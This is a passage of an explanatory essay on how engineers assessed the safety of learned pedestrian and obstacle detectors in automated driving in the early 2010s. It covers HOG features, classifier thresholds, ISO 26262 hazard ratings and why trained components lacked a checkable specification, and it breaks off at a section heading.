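# How the safety of learned perception in automated driving was assessed in the early 2010s, and why there was no accepted method

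## Learned perception in cars around 2010 to 2015

In automated driving, a machine does some or all of the driving, from keeping a distance, holding the lane or braking for an obstacle to making the whole journey. To do this it needs perception, which turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Between about 2010 and 2015, cars began to use learned components for perception. A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from fitting parameters to example data rather than from rules that a person wrote.

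Safety assessment means establishing, before a vehicle goes on sale, that it is acceptably safe. Car makers had well-tried methods for this, and from November 2011 they also had an international standard, ISO 26262. Those methods assumed that engineers had written the software from a complete specification. No such specification exists for a pedestrian detector trained on pictures. This was already true of the detectors of the period, which were not the deep neural networks used today. Engineers saw the mismatch and wrote about it, but they did not agree on how to deal with it.

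### From one camera frame to the brake

*Making Bertha See* (Franke, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2013) describes step by step how a research car that Daimler built in 2013 detected pedestrians. A stereo camera behind the windscreen delivered 25 frames a second, which left 40 milliseconds to process each one.

A pedestrian can appear anywhere in a frame and at any size, so the software first cut out rectangular windows that might contain one. The crudest way to do this is to slide a window over the whole image at many scales. To reduce the number of windows, the software computed about 400,000 distances per frame from the two images of the stereo pair and estimated the surface of the road. It then kept only the windows in which a figure of human height would be standing on the ground. It searched for pedestrians only up to 40 metres away.

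Raw pixel values are a poor input for the next step because they differ greatly between a person in a dark coat and the same person in a white one. Engineers therefore designed features, which are fixed calculations that turn pixels into numbers less sensitive to clothing and light. A leading method of the time was the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which Dalal and Triggs had introduced in 2005. At each pixel, the software computes the strength and direction of the change in brightness. It divides the window into small cells, commonly 8 by 8 pixels, and adds up the strengths in each cell separately for nine ranges of direction. It then rescales these sums over overlapping blocks of two by two cells, which removes differences in overall contrast, and joins them into a single list. A window of 48 by 96 pixels yields 1,980 numbers.

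The trained classifier comes next. In its simplest form, a linear support vector machine, it multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and compares the sum with a threshold:

*report a pedestrian if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₉₈₀x₁₉₈₀ + b > t*

The *x* are the features of the window, the *w* and *b* are the parameters set by training, and *t* is the threshold. Daimler's version also used texture features besides HOG, applied them to both the depth and brightness images, and combined several such classifiers.

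Nobody wrote the weights by hand, because nobody could state in terms of edge directions what distinguishes a person from a lamp post. In *Monocular Pedestrian Detection*, a comparison of detectors that appeared in December 2009, Enzweiler and Gavrila explain that the field turned to machine learning because it lacked such an explicit model. For their training data, people marked 3,915 pedestrians in video images by hand. Mirroring and small shifts turned these into 15,660 positive examples, and 6,744 pictures without pedestrians supplied the negative ones. Training searched for the weights that separate the two groups by the widest margin. Enzweiler and Gavrila then ran the classifier over the pictures without pedestrians, added 15,660 of its false alarms to the negative examples and trained it again. With HOG features, performance stopped improving after three such rounds.

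Every pedestrian in that training set was upright and fully visible. The formula still produced a score for a crouching child or a man half hidden by a parked van, but no engineer had decided what that score should be. The training examples determined some of the behavior that a designer would otherwise have specified. Enzweiler and Gavrila suspected this when they recalled an earlier experiment in which enlarging the training set helped more than choosing the best combination of features and classifier.

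A detection in a single frame was not enough to justify braking, so these systems used tracking, which links detections in successive frames into the path of one object. Enzweiler and Gavrila's simple tracker started a track when an object was detected in two consecutive frames and ended it after two misses. Daimler's car used a Kalman filter, which predicts the pedestrian's next position by assuming constant velocity and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The filter also estimates the pedestrian's speed across the road. Tracking can follow an object through frames where the detector misses it, and it suppresses false detections that appear only briefly. In most of Enzweiler and Gavrila's tests for use in a vehicle, it removed about 25 to 35 percent of false detections. It removed only 12.5 percent with the HOG detector at its slower, more thorough setting, because most of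 that detector's errors persisted from frame to frame. The detectors used different features but still tended to make errors in the same places, mainly where the image contained strong vertical structures.

The last step, the decision to brake, again used written rules. *Time to collision* is the distance to the pedestrian divided by the closing speed; related measures give the time left before full braking or a swerve would come too late. The Daimler prototype in *Steering and evasion assist* used such measures to choose its manoeuvre. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second, so it would reach a pedestrian 20 metres ahead in 1.4 seconds. Braking to a stop at 8 m/s² takes about 12 metres. The car must therefore start braking within about 0.6 seconds, or 14 frames, to stop in time, and every frame the tracker uses to confirm a detection reduces that margin.

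*Active pedestrian safety by automatic braking and evasive steering* (Keller, Dang and colleagues, 2011) reports track tests of such a system at up to 50 km/h. A dummy moved into the car's path from behind an obstruction, and in more than 40 trials the car carried out the intended manoeuvre, braking if a full stop was still possible and steering around the dummy if not. These trials are good evidence for the system's timing and vehicle control, but weaker evidence for its classifier, because they all used the same dummy.

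### The threshold and the ROC curve

Training sets the weights, but engineers choose the threshold *t*. With a high threshold, the system reports only clear cases and misses more pedestrians (false negatives). Lowering the threshold reduces these misses but makes the system report more pedestrians who are not there (false positives). The table gives invented results for a hypothetical test with 100 windows that contain a pedestrian and 10,000 that do not.

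| Threshold *t* | Pedestrians found | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 95 | 5 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 15 | 40 |
| 1.0 | 70 | 30 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 45 | 55 | 1 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of pedestrians found against the false positives at every threshold. Changing the threshold moves the system along its curve. Shifting the curve itself takes a better detector, through better features, more data or an additional sensor. In *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues from the testing company TÜV SÜD and the supplier Bosch wrote that optimisation might change the curve slightly but would not remove the trade-off between finding pedestrians and avoiding false positives. Deep networks later shifted such curves much further than that, but the trade-off remains.

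When Enzweiler and Gavrila set their detectors to find 70 percent of pedestrians, the HOG detector produced 0.045 false positives per frame and the other two produced 0.38 and 0.86. Their test drive ran at about 13 frames a second, so even the best of the three raised a false alarm roughly every 1.7 seconds before tracking. They estimated that a system that only sounds a warning should detect more than 80 percent of pedestrian tracks, with less than one false alarm in ten hours of city driving. Their best result at close to the processing speed a car needs fell far short of this, with about six false tracks a minute at 60 percent detection.

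Taken at face value, that is a shortfall of more than a factor of a thousand. Enzweiler and Gavrila reduced it to about a hundred, arguing that pedestrians on a collision course stay in view longer and are easier to detect as they come closer. They expected stereo vision to supply another factor of ten, and the last factor of ten would have to come from better classification. In *Pedestrian Detection*, Dollar, Wojek and colleagues (2011) benchmarked sixteen detectors on six data sets and also found the results disappointing for distant or partly hidden people.

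The right point on the curve depends on whether a person or the car is driving. According to Franke and colleagues, the designers of safety-critical assistance systems aimed for as few false positives as possible while keeping the detection rate "sufficiently high". A driver who is watching the road can make up for a missed obstacle, but can do little about a sudden full stop on an empty street. A self-driving car must detect nearly every obstacle and have an extremely low rate of false positives. No choice of *t* achieves both, so Daimler's engineers had to improve the algorithms.

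### What was on the road

Automatic emergency braking at first addressed only rear-end collisions, then covered more types of accident and braked earlier and harder, according to *Collision Warning with Full Auto Brake and Pedestrian Detection* (2010), a paper by Volvo engineers. The Volvo S60 of 2010 added pedestrians, which Volvo Cars' *Pedestrian Detection with full auto brake* (2010) described as a world first. The car warned the driver and applied full braking power if the driver did not respond in time. It could avoid hitting the pedestrian at speeds below 15 mph, according to Volvo Cars' *Volvo's New Automatic Braking Technology* (2009). A radar in the grille detected objects and measured their distance, and a camera behind the mirror classified them, an arrangement already described in Volvo Cars' *Collision Warning with Full Auto Brake* (2008). Classification was the task for which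 researchers relied on training.

According to Volvo Cars' instructions to owners, *Collision warning system*, the system can detect a pedestrian only if the person is visible at full length and at least 80 cm tall. It cannot detect anyone carrying larger items, and pedestrian detection switches off in darkness and in tunnels, even under lit street lamps.

Research cars aimed at the whole driving task, and most approached perception differently. In November 2007 DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, held its Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars through a mock town on a closed airfield in California. *Making Bertha Drive* (Ziegler, Dang and colleagues) recalls that the course had other traffic but no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, and that most of the successful teams used expensive laser scanners and radar, with cameras in a secondary role at most. Laser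 scanners measure distance directly. On this course a car could get far by knowing where objects were, with little need to identify them, so the task that most needed trained classifiers hardly arose.

Google's project began in 2009 and built on the experience of that race. Its cars relied mainly on a laser scanner on the roof and a detailed map from an earlier manual drive, with a colour camera for traffic lights. Neither Ziegler and colleagues nor Franke and colleagues say which parts of Google's software were trained.

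In August 2013 a modified Mercedes-Benz S-Class, which Daimler nicknamed Bertha, drove 103 km from Mannheim to Pforzheim in ordinary traffic, following the route of Bertha Benz's 1888 journey through towns and villages. It had no laser scanner and used cameras and radars close to those in production. The learned parts were the classifiers for pedestrians, vehicles and kerbs, and a small neural network that classified traffic lights. Stereo matching, tracking, route-following and control used conventional algorithms. A prepared map supplied lanes and right-of-way rules that the sensors could not reliably detect.

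The drive took place in six stages to keep the safety driver's shifts under 45 minutes. The driver never had to intervene suddenly, but on the first run the car twice stopped behind an obstacle and could not get past it without the driver's help. Ziegler and colleagues still rated its overall behaviour "far inferior" to that of an attentive human. Traffic lights were unexpectedly difficult. About a third of the 155 along the route were very hard to recognise, and at 100 metres the lit part of a signal covered only about two by two pixels, which Franke and colleagues regarded as the minimum for classification.

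Bertha's perception system predated the use of deep neural networks in cars by some years. A deep network has many layers and learns its own features from the pixels. In 2012 one won the ImageNet image recognition contest by a wide margin, and the research field moved to deep networks within a few years. In 2013 Daimler's car still used hand-designed features and support vector machines, and its traffic-light network followed a method from 2004.

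### Broken parts and misread scenes

In safety engineering for such systems, a *hazard* is a potential source of harm that the system's behaviour can create. For an emergency brake, one hazard is a hard stop on a clear road with a lorry close behind. A *safety goal* is a top-level requirement derived from a hazard. Spanfelner and colleagues give a matching example: "Unintended activation of the emergency brake must be prevented."

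*Verification* checks that a work product, such as a design document or a program module, meets its specification. *Validation* checks that the finished system is safe and fit for its real use, regardless of the specification. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all safety measures. There may be no explicit limit on how much of it is acceptable. In *Absicherungsstrategien für Fahrerassistenzsysteme mit Umfeldwahrnehmung*, a 2014 study for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, Weitzel, Winner and colleagues observe that the level society accepts on the road may follow from the safety technology in production cars and the abilities of drivers.

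Functional safety, the subject of ISO 26262, is protection against harm caused by malfunctions, such as a corroded cable, a flipped memory cell, or a programming error that sends the wrong value to the brake. Harm can also come from a part that works exactly as designed but misreads the scene, because of an underlying limit called a functional insufficiency. Weitzel and colleagues see this as the new risk in driver assistance that perceives its surroundings, because the car acts on a representation of the situation that can be wrong even when nothing is broken, for instance in a combination of circumstances that nobody considered during development.

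This can also happen in systems that don't use learning. Spanfelner and colleagues describe a court case about an airbag designed to fire at a certain acceleration, which its designers had taken to mean an accident. A pothole produced the same acceleration, and the airbag fired and led to an accident. The sensor had measured correctly and the program had followed its rule. Engineers can examine the rule in a simple device like this and estimate where it will go wrong, but for a trained pedestrian detector they have only 1,980 weights and a collection of pictures to examine.

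## Deriving requirements under ISO 26262, and the missing specification

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard on the road, set a safety goal that would prevent it, and break that goal down into requirements concrete enough to build and test. The 2011 edition covered the electrical and electronic systems of passenger cars up to 3.5 tonnes. Engineers can apply most of this process to an automatic emergency braking system without difficulty, but they run into trouble when they reach the trained classifier.

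### Rating the danger

Engineers first describe the system, which the standard calls the *item*, including what it should do, which parts it has and what it needs from the rest of the car. They then list the hazards that a malfunction could cause and combine each one with a driving situation to form a *hazardous event*. For the emergency brake, one such event is full braking for no reason on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

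The engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales. *Severity* runs from S0 (no injuries) through S1 (light or moderate injuries) and S2 (severe injuries that people will probably survive) to S3 (injuries that are fatal or that people may not survive). *Exposure* measures how often the driving situation occurs, up to E4 for one that occurs on almost every trip. *Controllability* measures how many drivers and other road users can avoid the harm. C0 means that people can generally control the event, C1 that at least 99 percent can avoid the harm, C2 that at least 90 percent can, and C3 that fewer than 90 percent can.

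A matrix in the standard turns the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a grade from A to D that sets how strict the development must be. Weitzel and colleagues reproduce this matrix, and its entries follow a simple sum. As long as no rating is zero:

*S + E + C = 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and 6 or less gives QM*

QM means that ordinary quality management is enough. ASIL D, the strictest level, limits dangerous hardware failures to fewer than one per 100 million hours of operation.

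Needlessly braking to a standstill in front of a lorry might be rated S3, E4 and C3, which add up to ten and give ASIL D. A team that expects nine in ten lorry drivers to avoid the crash would choose C2 instead and arrive at ASIL C. Early in a project, engineers have only a description of the intended function, so they have to estimate these ratings with help from studies and experience with earlier systems.

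In *Development of a Collision Avoidance Truck System from a Functional Safety Perspective*, Gradin and Ortman (2011), two students at the lorry maker Scania, recorded how such estimates are made. They applied the January 2011 final draft of ISO 26262 to a system that steers a lorry around a vehicle ahead when the driver can no longer avoid a collision. The standard did not cover lorries, but Scania expected a similar one for heavy vehicles and wanted to prepare. The students found six hazards and combined them with speeds, roads and weather into 60 hazardous events.

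In one of these events, the lorry swerves without cause on a highway in good weather, with so little steering force that most drivers could resist it. Gradin and Ortman chose E4 because lorries drive on highways in good weather on almost every trip. They chose S3 because they put the chance of a death above 10 percent if a lorry hits another vehicle. They believed that perhaps 99 percent of drivers would keep control, which is the criterion for C1, but neither had ever driven a lorry, so they chose C2 to be safe, which raised the result from ASIL B to ASIL C. They acknowledged that the standard requires a proper basis for each rating, such as tests or statistics.

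### How finer situations lower the grade

Engineers can lower the exposure rating by describing situations in more detail, a weakness that matters especially for perception. A team might split "motorway with a lorry close behind" into many narrower situations, such as the same scene at dusk, at dusk in light rain, and at dusk in light rain with the lorry 11 to 12 metres away. Each is rarer than the original situation, but the car will meet them just as often in total. Weitzel and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which engineers divide all driving into infinitely many situations and every one falls into class E1. The highest possible sum is then 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, so no event receives more than ASIL A, however dangerous the system is.

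The Scania ratings show a mild version of the effect. For a needless swerve with strong steering force at highway speed, Gradin and Ortman chose S3 and C3 in all weathers. They rated exposure E4 in good conditions, E3 on a slippery road and E2 in poor visibility, which gave ASIL D, C and B respectively. The lower ratings did no harm, because the students wrote one safety goal for all these events, and a safety goal takes the highest ASIL among the events it covers. The broad situation, driving in good conditions, was still on the list, so the goal stayed at ASIL D.

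The final draft also told engineers not to choose too many situations or describe them in too much detail, for this reason, so the extreme case would violate the standard's own instructions. Gradin and Ortman admitted that they had "quite many" situations, and compensated by choosing the higher exposure class whenever they were in doubt. The instruction is hard to apply to a camera or a radar. As Weitzel and colleagues point out, engineers need detail to find the critical situations, since whether rain matters may depend on how heavy it is. The detail that reveals a weakness in the sensor also makes the situation look rare, and the standard does not specify how much detail is too much.

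### From the safety goal to the code

The safety goal quoted earlier is that the emergency brake must not activate unintentionally. The *functional safety concept* states what the system must do to meet this goal, and the *technical safety concept* states how hardware and software will do it. Engineers use these concepts to derive separate requirements for the hardware and the software. Diagrams show the process as a V. Requirements become more detailed down the left side, programmers write the code at the bottom, and testers work up the right side, checking each level against the requirements opposite. The following requirements are invented but typical in form.

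| Level | Requirement for the emergency brake | Matching check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety goal and functional requirement | Brake only for a detected obstacle in the car's path | Safety validation of the vehicle |
| Technical requirement | The brake controller ignores a braking request that arrives more than 50 milliseconds late | System integration test |
| Software requirement | The software discards a request with a wrong checksum | Software acceptance test |
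| Module specification | The checksum function returns the correct value for any message | Module test |

At each level, verification must show that the new description adds detail without adding or contradicting behaviour. If it does so at every level, the finished code can be shown to meet the safety goal without anyone testing every journey the car might make.

Gradin and Ortman's work gives an example of such a chain for a conventional part of their system, a gateway that passes messages between two data networks. The gateway had requirements that a tester can mark as met or not met. It had to check for new messages every 10 milliseconds and process all those waiting within 5 milliseconds. When the lorry started, the gateway had to fill its external memory with ones, read them back and compare, then repeat the test with zeros.

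For the sensors, by contrast, the students required that the radar and camera "send correct data" and that the unit combining their measurements perform "a correct fusion", but they did not define "correct". They left out the software part of the standard and the testing, and worked out the technical requirements in full only for the gateway, so their thesis does not prove that nobody could have gone further. To do so, somebody would have had to define a vehicle in terms of radar echoes or pixels.

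They avoided the same question when they worded their safety goals. One goal forbids the system from applying steering force when "sensor data indicates that an evasive maneuver should not be done". They had considered a goal about the actual situation on the road, but rejected it because it would have required extra mechanisms to detect failures outside their system. They thought their version complied with the standard, although they expected it to make the vehicle less safe. A lorry that swerves around a car that exists only in its sensor data still meets this goal, so only the phrase "correct data" in the requirements rules out this error.

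### What engineers assume between two levels

Spanfelner and colleagues examined these steps in general terms in 2012. They call any description of the system a *system model*, whether it is a sentence or a finished program, as long as it assigns outputs to inputs. What leads from one system model to the next is a *deductive model*: the knowledge and assumptions that justify the step. If *A* is the more general description and *B* the more detailed one, the deductive model *F* translates the inputs *I*, the outputs *O* and the functions *f* of one into those of the other:

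*F: A → B, with I_A → I_B, O_A → O_B and f_A → f_B*

The general description of the emergency brake might list an input as "obstacle ahead", while the detailed one might list it as an object 20 metres away that the car is approaching at 14 metres a second. The deductive model determines which measured objects count as obstacles. Engineers make such assumptions even before they set the safety goal. The real aim is to prevent harm, and some unintended braking endangers no one. But the goal forbids all of it, on the assumption that it is always acceptable for the brake to stay off when it is not needed.

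A deductive model is complete if everything at one level has a counterpart at the other. If the translation is also unambiguous, testers can compare the two descriptions input by input. Spanfelner and colleagues distinguish several ways a model can fall short of this and call such models insufficient.

An *oversimplified* model treats cases as equal that engineers ought to keep apart. In June 2009, Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a case in which an airbag fired at a pothole. The airbag relied on such a model, which used acceleration as a proxy for an accident. This works well for most accelerations, since gentle braking is never a crash and an extreme jolt nearly always is. Only in a narrow band between them can the same reading come from either a crash or a hole in the road. The designers have to set their threshold in that band and accept that it will sometimes be wrong, but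 if the band is narrow enough, the ambiguity hardly matters in practice.

A *probabilistic* model is a special case of oversimplification. When sensor data is ambiguous, engineers add clues that make one interpretation more likely. For example, the system might more readily classify a vague upright shape as a pedestrian if it is beside a zebra crossing. These clues make the system more useful but its safety harder to establish. ISO 26262 uses probabilities only for hardware failures, where manufacturers have enough data to trust the rates. Spanfelner and colleagues knew of no data on such clues that the industry generally accepted.

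The model behind a trained classifier is *underspecified*, because engineers have specified its answers only for a set of sample pictures. They choose a type of function and tune its parameters to these samples. Machine learning is one method of tuning, and Spanfelner and colleagues also mention planned series of experiments.

They illustrate the risk with a straight line fitted to points on a sine curve. If all the samples lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the line *y = x* differs from *y = sin x* by at most about 0.02 in that range, so an engineer who checks the line against the samples will be satisfied. But at *x* = 3.14, the line gives 3.14, while the sine is nearly zero. Changing the slope and intercept cannot fix this, because the engineer chose the wrong type of function. A more flexible type, such as a deep neural network, could follow the sine curve. It could also follow countless other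 curves that pass through the same samples but differ outside that range, and the samples do not show which one is right.

### The drink can

An emergency brake for collisions with other vehicles can have several of these faults at once. In Spanfelner and colleagues' example, the car's only sensor is a radar, and the car should brake only when a collision has become unavoidable. Engineers must first decide which radar echoes represent a vehicle. Vehicles and their surroundings produce an unlimited variety of echoes, so the engineers can only work from samples, which leaves their model underspecified. The model is also oversimplified, because some different objects return echoes that the radar can't tell apart. The type of radar in the example did not measure height, so a drink can or a drain cover on the road could be mistaken for a car and trigger the brake.

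The decision to brake rests on further assumptions. Using physics alone, the system could establish only a few tenths of a second before impact that a collision is unavoidable. A car at 50 km/h covers about four metres in three tenths of a second, which is too short a distance for the brake to do much good. For the system to act earlier, the engineers have to assume something about reaction times, the state of the tyres and what other drivers will do, and any of these assumptions can be false on a particular day.

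A camera would probably recognise the can, but Spanfelner and colleagues reply that a better sensor moves the problem without removing it. They point to the dummy cars that developers use in tests. These are built to look like a real vehicle to the sensor but cause no damage in a crash, so a harmless object and a dangerous one produce the same measurement by design. Few drivers will meet a dummy car on a motorway, but designing one raises the same question of what a car is to a radar. Weitzel and colleagues describe how researchers tried to work out what a representative target should reflect by measuring the echoes of several real cars of different classes from various directions, which again gave them only a sample of cars.

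The engineers could also restrict the function so that the car brakes only for moving objects. The car would then ignore cans and drain covers, but it would also ignore a stationary car at the end of a traffic jam. A team makes the same trade-off between false alarms and missed obstacles when it sets a detector's threshold.

### Where the chain breaks

For a trained pedestrian detector, the left side of the V begins normally. The safety goal is to prevent unintended braking. The functional requirement is that the brake acts only for a detected obstacle, and a technical requirement might be that the camera unit reports pedestrians in the car's path at up to 40 metres. The software requirement should then state what the classifier has to do, most obviously that it must report a pedestrian exactly when the image window contains one. But no tester could check this for an arbitrary window without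 a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and developers trained a classifier because they had no such definition.

The programmers therefore receive a different kind of requirement, that the software compute the features, form their weighted sum and compare it with the threshold. These requirements are precise, and code can meet them fully, but they do not mention pedestrians. With different weights, the same program could detect letter boxes. It becomes specific to pedestrians only when training sets the weights, after the programmers have written most of the software. Spanfelner and colleagues locate the gap between the safety requirements on the system and those on its software. The safety goal never becomes a set of checkable requirements on the classifier, and the sample data remain its only specification for the task.

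The missing specification also limits testing on the right side of the V. Module and integration tests can show that the program does its arithmetic correctly and that the learning algorithm works as designed, down to each neuron in a neural network. But testers can check the classifier's output only against more labelled pictures. The team returns to the safety goal only during safety validation at the top of the V, when it tests the complete system without any verified steps beneath it.

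This also changes what counts as an error. For the programmers, an implementation is correct if it handles the examples properly. If the car then brakes for a shadow, they have not made a mistake in the usual sense, but there is still a systematic error relative to the safety goal, because somebody chose an unsuitable type of function or an inadequate set of examples. That choice violated no requirement in any software-level document.

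The classifier isn't strictly required to get even the examples right. The detectors described earlier missed some pedestrians at any usable threshold, and nobody rejected them for that alone. A team has to decide how many errors it will tolerate, so Spanfelner and colleagues ask for a definition of "adequate", meaning that the probability of remaining errors in the deductive model must be acceptably low. Such a definition limits how often the classifier may fail but, unlike a conventional specification, doesn't determine which pictures it may fail on.

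Weitzel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion two years later by another route. ISO 26262 treats a system as either meeting its specification, and therefore free of hazards, or having failed. It doesn't account for a system that misreads the scene when nothing is broken. The cause doesn't affect the ASIL rating, because a needless full stop is equally dangerous whether a broken chip or a shadow caused it. They therefore considered the standard a good starting point, but thought its methods for preventing the hazard were unsuitable in principle for systems of this kind. They compared the change needed in safety assessment to the addition of statistical physics to classical physics, and knew of no method that would close the gap at reasonable cost for systems with a high potential for harm.

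Separate standards for individual functions did not close the gap either. ISO 22839, which was in its final draft in 2013, set minimum requirements and tests for systems that reduce the effects of a collision with a vehicle ahead. Such standards prescribe tests of a function in exactly defined cases. Weitzel and colleagues did not accept these tests as proof of functional safety, and noted that the standards were never intended to provide it.

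### Airbags and stability control have imperfect models too

These problems are arguably not peculiar to learning. The airbag had an imperfect model, and so does electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid. Both went into millions of cars. Gradin and Ortman had described ISO 26262 as leaving out nominal performance, such as how powerful the brakes should be. A manufacturer might classify a pedestrian detector's mistakes as nominal performance and therefore outside functional safety. Spanfelner and colleagues argued that anyone who excludes functional insufficiencies for new assistance systems must, to be consistent, also exclude them for the airbag and stability control, which would make the standard largely useless. They wanted its second edition to deal with functional insufficiencies.

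The argument counts against excluding perception from the standard, but it does not show that engineers can treat a trained detector like an airbag. In the same paper, Spanfelner and colleagues explain that the airbag's model exists before anyone writes the software, so engineers can check it in advance against crash tests and experience. The trained model takes shape during development, after the team has chosen the type of function and built much of the system. They write that nobody can judge the effect of its gaps in advance, "even not theoretically".

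Statistical learning theory provides upper bounds on the error rate of some classifiers on new data. But these bounds hold only if the new data come from the same distribution as the training samples, which a car maker can hardly guarantee for every road and season. The bounds also apply only to the average error rate, so they cannot be used to predict which pedestrians the detector will miss.

Spanfelner and colleagues are not entirely consistent about the older systems. They write in their introduction that the physical models behind anti-lock brakes and stability control are complete enough to demonstrate that the design is safe, but they later list stability control among the functions with insufficient models. The two statements are compatible if "complete enough" means that the region where the model is doubtful is small and engineers know where it is. On that reading, every model has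 errors, and a learned model differs because nobody can identify the region where its errors occur.

The difference affects how engineers can correct a failure. After the pothole accident, an engineer could state the faulty rule in one sentence. The team could then raise the threshold or add a second condition, and work out which real crashes the airbag might then miss. After a detector overlooks a crouching child, the team can add pictures of crouching children and retrain it, but retraining may change any of the 1,980 weights, and therefore the scores of pictures that the detector previously classified correctly.

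## Checking the trained component itself

Before a software module goes into a car, its developers review the code, test it, measure how much of it the tests cover and search it for common programming errors. For a critical module, they may also prove mathematically that the code meets its specification. They can do all of this with a pedestrian detector's code, but the detector's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which these tools treat only as data.

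### Ordinary software checks on a pedestrian detector

In a code review, colleagues read the program and compare it with its requirements. Reviewers of a HOG detector can confirm that the cells measure 8 by 8 pixels and that the formula for the score is right, but no document states what any of its 1,980 learned weights should be. Because the classifier is linear, reviewers can lay the weights out as a picture. Dalal and Triggs did this in 2005 and found that their detector responded mainly to outlines, especially those of the head, shoulders and feet. A reviewer could reject a detector whose largest weights lay on the pavement. The picture is much less useful for judging whether the detector would recognise a crouching child, because the score depends on the sum of all the weighted features. No such picture exists for a deep network, because each layer works on the results of the layer before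 it.

A unit test feeds a module an input and compares the output with the expected one. A tester can check the arithmetic this way, working out by hand what the HOG code should return for a window with a single vertical edge and using a calculator for the weighted sum.

Code coverage measures how thoroughly such tests exercise the program. ISO 26262 lists three measures. *Statement coverage* is the share of statements the tests execute, and *branch coverage* is the share of branches they take. *Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a car brakes if the system has confirmed a pedestrian, the time to collision is short and the driver is not already braking hard. Four tests achieve MC/DC for these three conditions, and an engineer can describe the traffic situation behind each test. The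 linear classifier contains a single decision, whether the score exceeds the threshold. One window scoring above the threshold and one below it fully cover that decision on all three measures, and every other window runs through the same code.

Coverage rules require a test of every neuron in a neural network, even before training. In 2012, Spanfelner and colleagues agreed that "it must be demonstrated that neurons behave like neurons", but they drew no conclusion about the safety goal from such tests. That would also require showing that the neurons in combination can learn the relevant relations in the car's surroundings.

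Researchers later tried to measure test coverage by neurons instead of code, counting how many neurons respond strongly to at least one test picture. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared generated test sets and found that those with higher coverage exposed fewer defects and contained pictures that looked less natural.

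Static analysis examines code without running it and can find errors that tests miss. For instance, the HOG calculation divides the sums in each block by their overall size, which is zero if the block shows an evenly grey wall. A static analysis tool can report the possible division by zero, and the programmers can add a small constant to prevent it. This improves safety because the fault might otherwise stop the detector in traffic, but the tool does not check whether the detector's weights are right.

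A formal proof covers every possible input, but it needs an exact statement to prove. Such a statement exists for a checksum function and for the sum in the classifier, but not for recognising pedestrians, because that task has no specification.

### How much of ISO 26262 carries over

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined which techniques in the software part of the standard remain usable for trained components. They counted 75 techniques, 34 for individual software units and the rest for the architecture that connects them. They assumed that only units would be trained and that programmers would write the architecture.

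About 40 percent of the unit-level techniques, or roughly 14 of the 34, don't apply to a trained model. For example, the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose is irrelevant because a trained model has no variable names. Other techniques need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which people follow the program step by step. A significant share applies unchanged, mostly techniques that treat the unit as a black box. Fault injection also carries over, since testers can cut connections in a neural network or change its weights at random and observe the effect.

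These figures show whether engineers can carry out a technique, but give little indication of what they learn from it. Randomly changing a detector's weights shows how well it withstands memory faults, but a detector without such faults can still miss a child. Salay and colleagues also noticed that most of the highly recommended techniques that can be applied to a trained component are for the lower ASILs, whereas unintended emergency braking can be rated ASIL C or D.

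In a longer follow-up report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) counted 83 methods and gave highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones. They considered the lack of a specification and the lack of interpretability separately. If a model has no specification but people can interpret it, about half of the weighted verification and testing methods still apply. If it has a specification but nobody can interpret it, 97 percent of the testing methods still apply but only 26 percent of the verification methods do, because people can't review the model. A deep pedestrian detector has both problems, so at most 26 percent of the verification methods and about half of the testing methods can apply to it.

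They also found that trained detectors conflict with the standard's rules for testing. The standard requires unit tests to demonstrate the specified functionality, so every failure on a test set is serious and needs careful assessment. Programmers can meet this requirement because they can fix any error on an input they know about, but developers release trained detectors with known errors.

Salay and colleagues proposed rewriting the requirements in terms of their purpose. The rule about variable names exists to make code easier to understand, so the standard could instead ask for any accepted way to increase clarity. They also suggested partial specifications, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet (2.7 metres) tall. A car with stereo vision can estimate an object's height from its size in the image and its distance, and discard a "pedestrian" four metres tall. This removes some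 false positives but does not help find pedestrians the detector has missed.

### What Swedish engineers asked

Engineers in industry ran into the same difficulties. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports on six workshops in a Swedish research project with the lorry maker AB Volvo, Volvo Cars and two engineering firms. The participants discussed a camera that detects animals on the road.

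The workshops produced a list of open questions about ISO 26262. The participants did not know whether a deep network counts as a single software unit or as a larger component, what test coverage would be sufficient for it, or which measure of accuracy its requirements should use. They also asked whether a wrong classification could count as a hardware failure, for which the standard sets numerical targets.

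This last idea is attractive because engineers already accept that hardware sometimes fails, but the targets apply to random failures, such as identical memory chips wearing out at different times. Cars with the same weights will all misread the same picture in the same way. If a bridge casts a shadow that looks like an animal, every car of that model may brake there on every sunny afternoon. The error repeats like a software fault, but developers can express it only as a rate, as they do for hardware failures. The 2011 standard has no category for an error with both properties.

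In the summer of 2017, Borg and colleagues also surveyed 49 practitioners, 20 of them mainly in the automotive industry. Twenty-nine agreed that their organisations regarded the verification and validation of machine learning as particularly difficult, and only ten thought their organisations were well prepared for it. The researchers recruited respondents through their own network and LinkedIn groups, and no respondent claimed to be an expert in machine learning, so the figures reflect concern among safety engineers and can't represent the industry as a whole.

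The literature review in the same project found 64 papers, with publications peaking between 2002 and 2007 and again between 2013 and 2016. The earlier papers were mainly about neural networks for flight control, and the later ones were mainly about cars. Borg and colleagues therefore recommended that car makers learn from aerospace.

### Certifying neural networks before 2012

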